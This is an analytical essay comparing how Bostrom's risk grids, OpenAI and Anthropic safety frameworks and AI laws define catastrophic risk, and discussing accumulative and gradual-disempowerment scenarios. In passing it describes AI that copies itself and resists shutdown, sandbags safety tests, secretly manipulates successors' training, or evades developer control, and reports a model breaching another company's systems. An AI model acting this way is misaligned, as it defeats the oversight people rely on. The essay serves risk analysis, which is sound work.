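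| Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths today, is 800 times the 2025 study's threshold of one million. This difference could mislead readers who see only the word "catastrophic" into thinking that experts had become far more pessimistic since 2022. The institute's estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity were no higher in 2026 than in the tournament, although the panels were different and the newer forecasts depended on the speed of AI progress.

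Financial thresholds are even easier to meet, because a loss of $100 billion need not involve any deaths. The institute's experts also forecast how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. Even with slow AI progress, the median forecast was $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, so cumulative losses would pass $100 billion by about 2029. Much of that crime would happen without AI, but a loss of that size could be ordinary when spread over several years.

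Differences in definition can also make disagreement look larger or smaller. The institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and described the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. After long discussions, the groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still about 20 percentage points apart. They were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics, who thought an existential catastrophe this century very unlikely, gave this a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group gave it 40 per cent. The broader question changed both the outcomes and the deadline, so it is unclear which change narrowed the gap more.

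## "Catastrophic" in AI company policies and laws

California's main law on advanced AI uses the term "catastrophic risk" for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Bostrom and Cirkovic thought 10,000 deaths were too few for a global catastrophe but 10 million, or 200,000 times the Californian figure, were enough. AI companies' own definitions differ from the law and from one another, and OpenAI uses two at the same time.

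### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". It adds that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". As in the 2008 book, existential risks are a subset of catastrophic risks. The lower limit is much vaguer than the book's, since "many" could mean thirty people or thirty million.

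The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition no longer mentions existential risk. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with many smaller harms by other means.

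OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it passes four more tests. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability, the harm must not have been possible with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

That last test comes closest to Bostrom's idea of permanence, but the "or" makes it much weaker. A cyberattack that shut a country's hospitals for a week would meet it because the damage would be immediate, even though people could repair it. Bostrom never counts a repairable loss as existential, however sudden it is.

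OpenAI tracks three areas under the 2025 framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Some outcomes it describes far exceed its own minimum. For example, it thinks a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst on the US government's list could cause millions of deaths. The third area is the nearest to Bostrom's top category, because OpenAI worries that AI research could accelerate until people can no longer control the system, though it doesn't specify what would happen to them afterwards.

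In 2023 OpenAI also tracked persuasion, and warned that AI able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. A tyranny built that way might kill few people, so a definition based on deaths could easily exclude it, but Bostrom's grid would include it. The 2025 version does not list persuasion among either the tracked areas or the areas for further research.

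OpenAI published its second definition in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law in California and the European Union. The document defines "systemic risk" to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are about 40 times as high for deaths and 200 times as high for money, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. When it announced the new one, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

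The 2025 definition may soon change. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises only that the framework will "evolve". It describes changes to how OpenAI monitors, trains and contains its models, but proposes no new minimum size of harm. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model.

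### Anthropic's move in the other direction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines catastrophic risk without figures, as "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

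So the meaning of "catastrophic" has not narrowed everywhere. OpenAI removed existential risk from its original definition, while Anthropic, whose first definition referred to thousands of deaths, now gives existential threats as its first example.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy does imply a number. It concerns AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 exceeded the 2008 book's threshold for economic damage and, on one of the two death counts, its threshold for deaths. Of all these definitions, this one is closest to the 2008 category, but the match is probably a coincidence, because COVID-19 is an obvious comparison for anyone writing about biological weapons in the 2020s.

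Another threshold concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI used inside the company might secretly manipulate the training of its successors. This would not count as a catastrophe under a definition based on casualties, because nobody would be hurt at the time. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, so the sabotage could itself qualify if it raised the odds of a ruined future enough.

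### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, better known as SB 53, concerns the most capable AI models, called frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

An incident of that size counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's version of the threshold mentions only "fatalities", although the law also counts serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed no one could therefore meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's.

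A permanent AI takeover that killed no one could fall short of California's threshold, just as it would fall outside the forecasting tournament's definitions. It would meet the law's requirement that the AI systems evade human control, but it might cause no casualties or property damage. An AI cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion worth of factory equipment would exceed the threshold.

A year earlier, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It used the term "critical harm", which covered "mass casualties", without giving a number, and $500 million in damage from certain causes. New York's legislature used the same term in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It later amended the act to bring it closer to the law California enacted.

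The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty figure. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. This definition is broad enough to include harm that kills no one. OpenAI's framework, written partly to meet EU requirements, includes manipulation of public opinion and elections alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

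### The definitions on the 2008 grid

The last column of the table gives the lowest cell in which a qualifying harm could fall on Bostrom and Cirkovic's grid.

| Text | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money | Single incident? | Extinction or irreversibility | Lowest cell, 2008 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many" people killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Existential risk | Local, endurable |
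| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | "Irremediable" harm, as an alternative to instantaneous | Local, endurable |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Yes | Neither | Local, endurable |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | Not specified | Existential threats | Global, endurable |
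| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Neither | Local, endurable |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | Not specified | Neither | Local, endurable |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Not specified | Neither | Local, endurable |

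Under all but one of the definitions, the least severe harm that counts as catastrophic falls in the same cell as a recession in one country, because a region can recover from a large financial loss. If people die, the harm also belongs under "terminal" for the victims, but it is still local. Both cells lie outside the four that Bostrom and Cirkovic assigned to global catastrophic risks. The exception is Anthropic's definition, whose least severe examples clearly fall in the global row.

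None of these definitions has an upper limit. In California, an engineered pandemic would count as a catastrophic risk whether it killed 60 people or everyone. Two risks that share the term may therefore differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

OpenAI's 2025 figure of 2,000 deaths is well below the 10,000 that Bostrom and Cirkovic called too small in their 2008 book, but its figure of $200 billion is 20 times the $10 billion they paired with it. California's figures are both below those in the book, by a factor of 200 for deaths and 10 for money.

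The pairs also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. One death corresponds to $1 million in the 2008 definition, one death or serious injury to $20 million in California's, and one death to about $100 million at OpenAI's minimum. The newer definitions therefore give deaths more weight relative to money than the 2008 figures did, so a disaster that kills people will reach the threshold sooner than one that mainly destroys wealth.

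### What the thresholds are for

The grid helps people decide which dangers deserve study and money. A company policy has to set out when engineers should add safeguards or stop, and they need to act before thousands of people die. OpenAI therefore describes how AI might cause such harm, identifies the capability an AI would need, and tests its models for that capability.

A model that reaches the "High" level must have strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level it needs them even during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. Google DeepMind also builds its Frontier Safety Framework around capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version that covers more kinds of risk.

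OpenAI, for example, designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation did not require any deaths to have occurred. As soon as the company thought Astra might reach that level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

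Once a company has chosen the capabilities to test for, the casualty figure makes little difference. OpenAI lowered its figure from thousands of deaths to 50 and left the tests more or less unchanged. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the highest level in the framework with the 50-death figure has almost the same wording as the Critical level in the earlier framework. That is reasonable, because a test of an AI's abilities can't show whether a new plague it designed would kill 50 people or 50 million.

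OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the relevant capability, but Bostrom and Cirkovic warned against considering only the risks with good data. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by keeping a second list of areas for research. These include AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, AI that deliberately underperforms in safety tests, and AI that undermines the safeguards placed on it. These are some of the more plausible routes to a permanent loss of control, but they receive less formal treatment than cyberattacks because they are harder to measure.

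Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic's most exact threshold is based on the speed of AI research rather than casualties. It is met if AI could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, multiplying the effective scale by 81 (9 × 9).

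The laws, too, are first triggered by something other than harm, using figures that officials can check before anyone gets hurt. California's rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

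The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a Californian developer must assess, which employee warnings the law protects, and which harms the company must report to the state. A low death threshold is sensible for reporting. If the law required a report only after 10 million deaths, officials would learn nothing from smaller accidents, and the report would arrive too late to help.

Fifty casualties are also much easier to establish than a loss of humanity's potential, but the law is still open to interpretation. Suppose an AI releases a computer worm that spreads through 1,000 companies over three months and destroys $2 million worth of equipment at each. If a court treats the outbreak as one incident, the damage totals $2 billion, twice the threshold. If it treats each company as a separate incident, the damage from each is far below the threshold. The definition excludes harms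 that build up without any identifiable incident.

### Where the numbers came from

OpenAI's figures probably came from Anthropic, which had offered them only as examples. Anthropic mentioned thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in September 2023. OpenAI used the same sum of money three months later and the same number of deaths in 2025. It didn't credit anyone for the figures, but its 2023 document credited other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", the name Anthropic had given its own policy.

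The legal figures are harder to trace. In less than two years, legislators in two states wrote bills with very similar aims but moved from "mass casualties" to thresholds of 100 and 50 casualties, and from $500 million to $1 billion. The numbers would probably have varied less if legislators had calculated how much harm society can absorb. They look more like round numbers that enough legislators could accept. US weapons law is not an obvious source either, because the federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction has no minimum number of victims.

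### Influence or shared vocabulary

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If the companies took their categories from Bostrom's grids, his ideas could have reached legislators indirectly.

The best evidence for the first step is OpenAI's 2023 definition, which treated existential risk as a kind of catastrophic risk, as the 2008 book did. Anthropic's current wording does the same for existential threats. The pairing of deaths with economic losses also appears in the 2008 book, but this is weak evidence because people have long described earthquakes and hurricanes that way.

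OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for tracking a danger, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In the 2026 document, it also cites international and American standards for managing AI risk, and the proposal for responsible scaling policies by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The sources OpenAI acknowledges are recent documents about how to run a safety programme, and none of them is a theory of how bad different disasters would be.

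Unlike the grid, most of the definitions do not separate scope from severity. California's definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 people who break bones and recover count the same as 51 people who die. OpenAI's 2025 definition does the same with death and "grave injury". None of the numerical thresholds include future generations, who make up the top row of the 2008 grid.

There is better evidence that company policies influenced laws than that the grids influenced company policies, but the laws adopted the companies' procedures more than their measures of severity. California requires large developers to publish a framework, assess their models and describe their safeguards, which several companies were already doing voluntarily. It didn't adopt the companies' figure of thousands of deaths. The grids may well have influenced how the first company policies described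 the worst outcomes, but there is little sign of them in the laws beyond the word "catastrophic".

In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic defined "*global* catastrophic risk", which leaves room for smaller catastrophes. Congress kept "global" in its 2022 Act, but California's legislators left it out. An explosion that kills 60 people in one city can therefore meet California's definition without contradicting the book.

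## Slow harms, present harms and the causes a grid leaves out

California's law counts an incident as catastrophic only if an AI model contributed to it in one of a few specified ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Bostrom's grid does not include causes, so an asteroid impact, a nuclear war and an engineered plague can share a cell. Preventing these disasters also requires knowing how each one would kill people and when people could still stop it.

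### How a disaster becomes global

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) sorts disasters that could kill much of humanity according to which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption, beyond a certain point, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Some are natural, such as the water cycle or the organs of the human body, and others are made by people, such as health services and the food supply.

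In one example, a large asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it. The impact raises dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for so long that the food system fails and people can't make up the loss. If the dust settled over a single region, harvests would fail there, but farmers elsewhere could keep most of humanity alive.

A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could also block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest considering the three dangers together and looking for measures that would help against all of them, such as ways of producing food without sunlight. A government that studied each danger separately might decide that each was too unlikely to justify the cost of such measures. The 2008 book's division by cause also obscures the connection, because it separates natural disasters from hostile acts.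 Producing food without sunlight would do little against an equally deadly plague, which attacks the body directly and spreads through airports.

Two pandemics can also damage the same systems and spread in the same way but need different precautions. One might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because a virus escaped from a laboratory. Avin and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it, and a country with that conflict of interest needs a different regulator as well as better equipment.

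### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies risks by the points at which people could intervene. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Resilience depends partly on luck and geography, since some people live in isolation for months at a time or have several years of stored food.

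Each risk gets one label per layer. For example, a virus that terrorists engineer and release is "malicious" in origin. It is "cascading" in how it grows, because it spreads through many moderate steps, and a "vector" risk in how it reaches the last survivors. The origin labels depend on how many people cause the harm and whether they foresee or intend it.

| Origin | Who causes it | Example | Possible prevention |
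|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Nobody | Asteroid impact | Detection and deflection |
| Unseen | A few people who don't know of the danger | An experiment with a new technology | Cautious norms, regular searches for new risks |
| Accident | A few people who foresee the danger but don't intend it | A nuclear war that starts through a technical fault | Failsafe systems |
| Malicious | A few people who intend harm | Release of an engineered virus | Limits on access to dangerous information |
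| Latent | Many people who don't know of the danger | Burning fossil fuels before anyone understood the effect on the climate | Regular searches for new risks |
| Commons | Many people who know of the danger but don't intend it | Failure to act together on global warming | International cooperation |
| Conflict | Many people who intend harm | War or genocide | International cooperation |

Avin and colleagues' scheme is more useful for deciding which systems to protect and which experts to consult, while the three layers are more useful for deciding when to act. Limits on access to dangerous information might stop many kinds of malicious attack, whatever system the attackers targeted, but they would do nothing about a natural pandemic, even one that spread exactly as an engineered one would.

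The layers also give a simple formula. If A is the chance of a catastrophe, B the chance that it becomes global, and C the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction, then

chance of extinction = A × B × C.

Suppose A is 10 per cent, B is 20 per cent and C is 5 per cent. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 per cent, and halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.05 per cent. Only the relative size of the change matters, as the reference entry *Defense in depth* points out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

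The formula alone doesn't determine how to divide a budget, because a halving may cost far more at one layer than at another. The formula also counts only extinction. Halving A would also halve the number of smaller catastrophes, whereas halving C saves nobody unless a global catastrophe has already happened. People who care about present deaths as well as extinction therefore have another reason to favour prevention.

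On Bostrom's grid, response and resilience correspond roughly to the borders between rows. A successful response keeps a local disaster from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global one from becoming pan-generational. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave existential catastrophes with survivors, such as a permanent tyranny, outside the scope of their paper.

Risk factors weaken humanity's defences against catastrophe but don't threaten extinction themselves. Bad global governance is an example. It is hard to place on the grid because much of its harm comes from making other disasters more likely or harder to stop. Some AI scenarios consist almost entirely of such factors.

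### Small harms that add up

Writers on existential risk from AI have usually imagined a very powerful system that destroys or overpowers humanity fairly quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and quotes Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

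Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a 2040 scenario. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then AI-driven cyberattacks hit power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover. She calls this the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

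Interaction between such harms can greatly increase the risk of collapse. As an invented example, suppose that a huge blackout would normally have a 0.01 per cent chance of leading to permanent collapse, and that each of five weaknesses in society triples this chance. One weakness alone raises it to 0.03 per cent, an increase of 0.02 percentage points. All five raise it to about 2.4 per cent, an increase about 24 times the sum of the five separate increases.

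On the 2013 grid, each weakness might be local and endurable, while the collapse is pan-generational and crushing. Someone who sorted the harms one at a time would place none of them near the corner for the broadest and most severe risks. But the grid classifies outcomes, so a user can enter the collapse as its own outcome, just as Kaplan and Garrick would list it as a separate scenario. The user still has to think of the combination of weaknesses first, and neither axis helps with that.

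The accumulative hypothesis is closer to the decisive one than it may seem, because it also includes a triggering event. The main difference is how much of the damage comes before that event. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which counts lost expected value, most of the catastrophe might already have happened by the time the triggering event occurred.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. The scenario also doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild, as Bostrom would require.

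Kasirzadeh also responds to the worry that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. She thinks the complexity makes the model more realistic. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know how much disruption is too much, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later research.

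Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) offer a more modest version of the idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They suggest ways existing AI could affect the existential risk from sources researchers had already identified. On this view, AI could add to the risk without causing a collapse by itself, for example by making a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely or harder to contain.

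### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less obvious, that these systems can't function without people.

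In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies therefore have to produce what people want and hire people to produce it. States rely on citizens for taxes, and even a dictator relies on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less need to keep people satisfied.

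Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded mainly by oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, so citizens have less influence over them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits could become similarly unresponsive to its citizens, and automated security forces would make protest less effective.

This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that insists on human supervision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. People might therefore have sensible reasons for each decision to replace humans with AI. Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems follow instructions is not enough to prevent this outcome.

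They expect readers to reply that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies with growing economic power would use it to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They also doubt that one part of society could reliably protect another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

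*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control by its causes, which it describes as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Because no single system is at fault, it recommends managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Both steps seem sensible, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the second could protect people's incomes while reducing their power.

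Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The table places both on the 2013 grid, along with some steps that might lead to a slow catastrophe.

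| Event or outcome | Cell on the 2013 grid |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes disrupt an election in one country | Local, endurable |
| AI puts most office workers in one region out of work | Local, endurable |
| A tax office run by AI makes fewer mistakes | None, because nobody is harmed |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Pan-generational, crushing |
| Permanent relative disempowerment | No clear cell |
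| Permanent absolute disempowerment | Pan-generational, crushing |

Some steps towards disempowerment wouldn't appear on the grid because, on their own, they are improvements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI-run states to offer benefits such as lower crime and more efficient public services. Adding up harms, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, would therefore miss part of the danger. An analyst would also have to ask who could still change course after each step.

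Permanent relative disempowerment, like the comfortable plateau, could be existential without being crushing. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of potential, even if nobody's life becomes worse than it is now. People who mainly value comfort and safety might not consider it a catastrophe.

### Resistance and differences between countries

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. Their scenarios contain feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. But people who lose their jobs or influence may organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may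 be better at organising than earlier workers were.

He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly, so both may avoid some of the disruption the United States experiences, or experience it differently.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt but expect AI-enabled surveillance and policing to make it increasingly difficult. The historical examples don't refute this, since Jedlička concedes that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The point about countries is a stronger objection, because Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent. If even one large region kept people in charge, it might later help others regain control. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such a region would fall behind its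 rivals and have to copy them. Their argument therefore depends heavily on how much a country would lose by keeping humans in important roles, which nobody has measured.

Resistance might not make the outcome safer. Jedlička warns that the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before the technology arrives. A revolt might stop a slow decline, or it might be the triggering event in a scenario like Kasirzadeh's.

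### Harms that are happening now

Several parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario, including discrimination and surveillance, already harm people. AI ethics scholars, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and critics of existential risk research such as Torres object that a ranking by scope and permanence puts these harms last, along with the abuse of workers. Their objection goes beyond the dispute over Bostrom's "ripples", which concerned past disasters, because people can still act on present harms.

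In 2018, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini published a study of how the accuracy of commercial gender classification software differed between groups of people. Five years later, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, left Google to speak about existential risk. Kasirzadeh reports an interview in which he said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

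The objection is partly right about the grid, but "last" is too strong. When a biased hiring system denies jobs to thousands of people in one country, the harm is local and endurable, so the grid ranks it below every harm that is both wider and at least as severe. If faulty face recognition sent an innocent person to prison for life, the harm would be personal and crushing. The grid doesn't rank that below a recession, or even the destruction of humanity's cultural heritage, because those harms are wider but less severe.

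A more serious problem is that the grid doesn't record who suffers. Suppose one bank's software wrongly rejects a thousand loan applicants at random, and another's wrongly rejects a thousand because of their ethnicity. The harms have about the same scope and severity, but most people would consider the second worse, because it is unjust and may add to earlier injustice. Neither axis shows this difference, and a third axis for probability wouldn't either.

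Defenders of the grid can reply that it ranks harms only by size. Even Avin and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for global catastrophes, say that priorities also depend on probability, effectiveness and cost. A small harm that is certain and easy to prevent can therefore deserve money before a huge one that is unlikely or hard to prevent.

Suppose a biased hospital algorithm causes 100 early deaths a year, and a $1 million project has an 80 per cent chance of preventing them for ten years. That project would save 800 lives in expectation. Another $1 million project that lowers the chance of all 8 billion people dying by one in 100 million would save 80. Correcting the algorithm would save ten times as many lives in expectation, although the algorithm's harm is far lower on the grid.

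However, this reply works only on some views about the future. On Bostrom's estimate of future lives, the second project is worth 100 million lives, and the algorithm hardly matters by comparison. Anyone who accepts such calculations will nearly always prioritize the far corner of the grid, whatever the alternatives cost. Critics are right that Bostrom's argument implies this, though the implication comes from his assumptions about future people rather than from the grid.

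The accumulative hypothesis offers another way to bring the two sides together, since work against manipulation or surveillance could also make a later collapse less likely. Kasirzadeh therefore argues against separating ethical and existential risks. This shared benefit is a good reason for the two groups of researchers to cooperate, but it would be odd to protect people from discrimination only because their mistreatment might eventually endanger civilisation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, and against defining the whole field by catastrophic risks.

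### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The critics also make the factual claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that the focus on a distant catastrophe suits technology companies, which would rather not discuss the damage their products are already doing. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports a similar worry from interviews. One scholar remarked that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, which doesn't show that the greatest risk lies there.

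*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. They clearly can, but they may not do so in practice. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds largely unsupported the claim that warnings about existential risk distract from immediate problems, because attention to those problems hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown. This evidence is weak, since attention might have grown even faster without the warnings.

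Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology and preregistered the hypotheses for each experiment.

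Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

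The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average answer. "Significant" means statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Judgement | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | +0.31, not significant |
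| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.14, not significant |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, at least on the five-point scale. Most answers about immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more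 capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

The paper's title, which says that existential narratives "do not distract", is a little stronger than these results support, since a small effect could have gone undetected. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

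The experiments also can't show whether warnings of extinction affect funding or regulation. Participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. Five headlines in a survey are a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and the public's opinions may differ from those of the officials and donors who make such choices.

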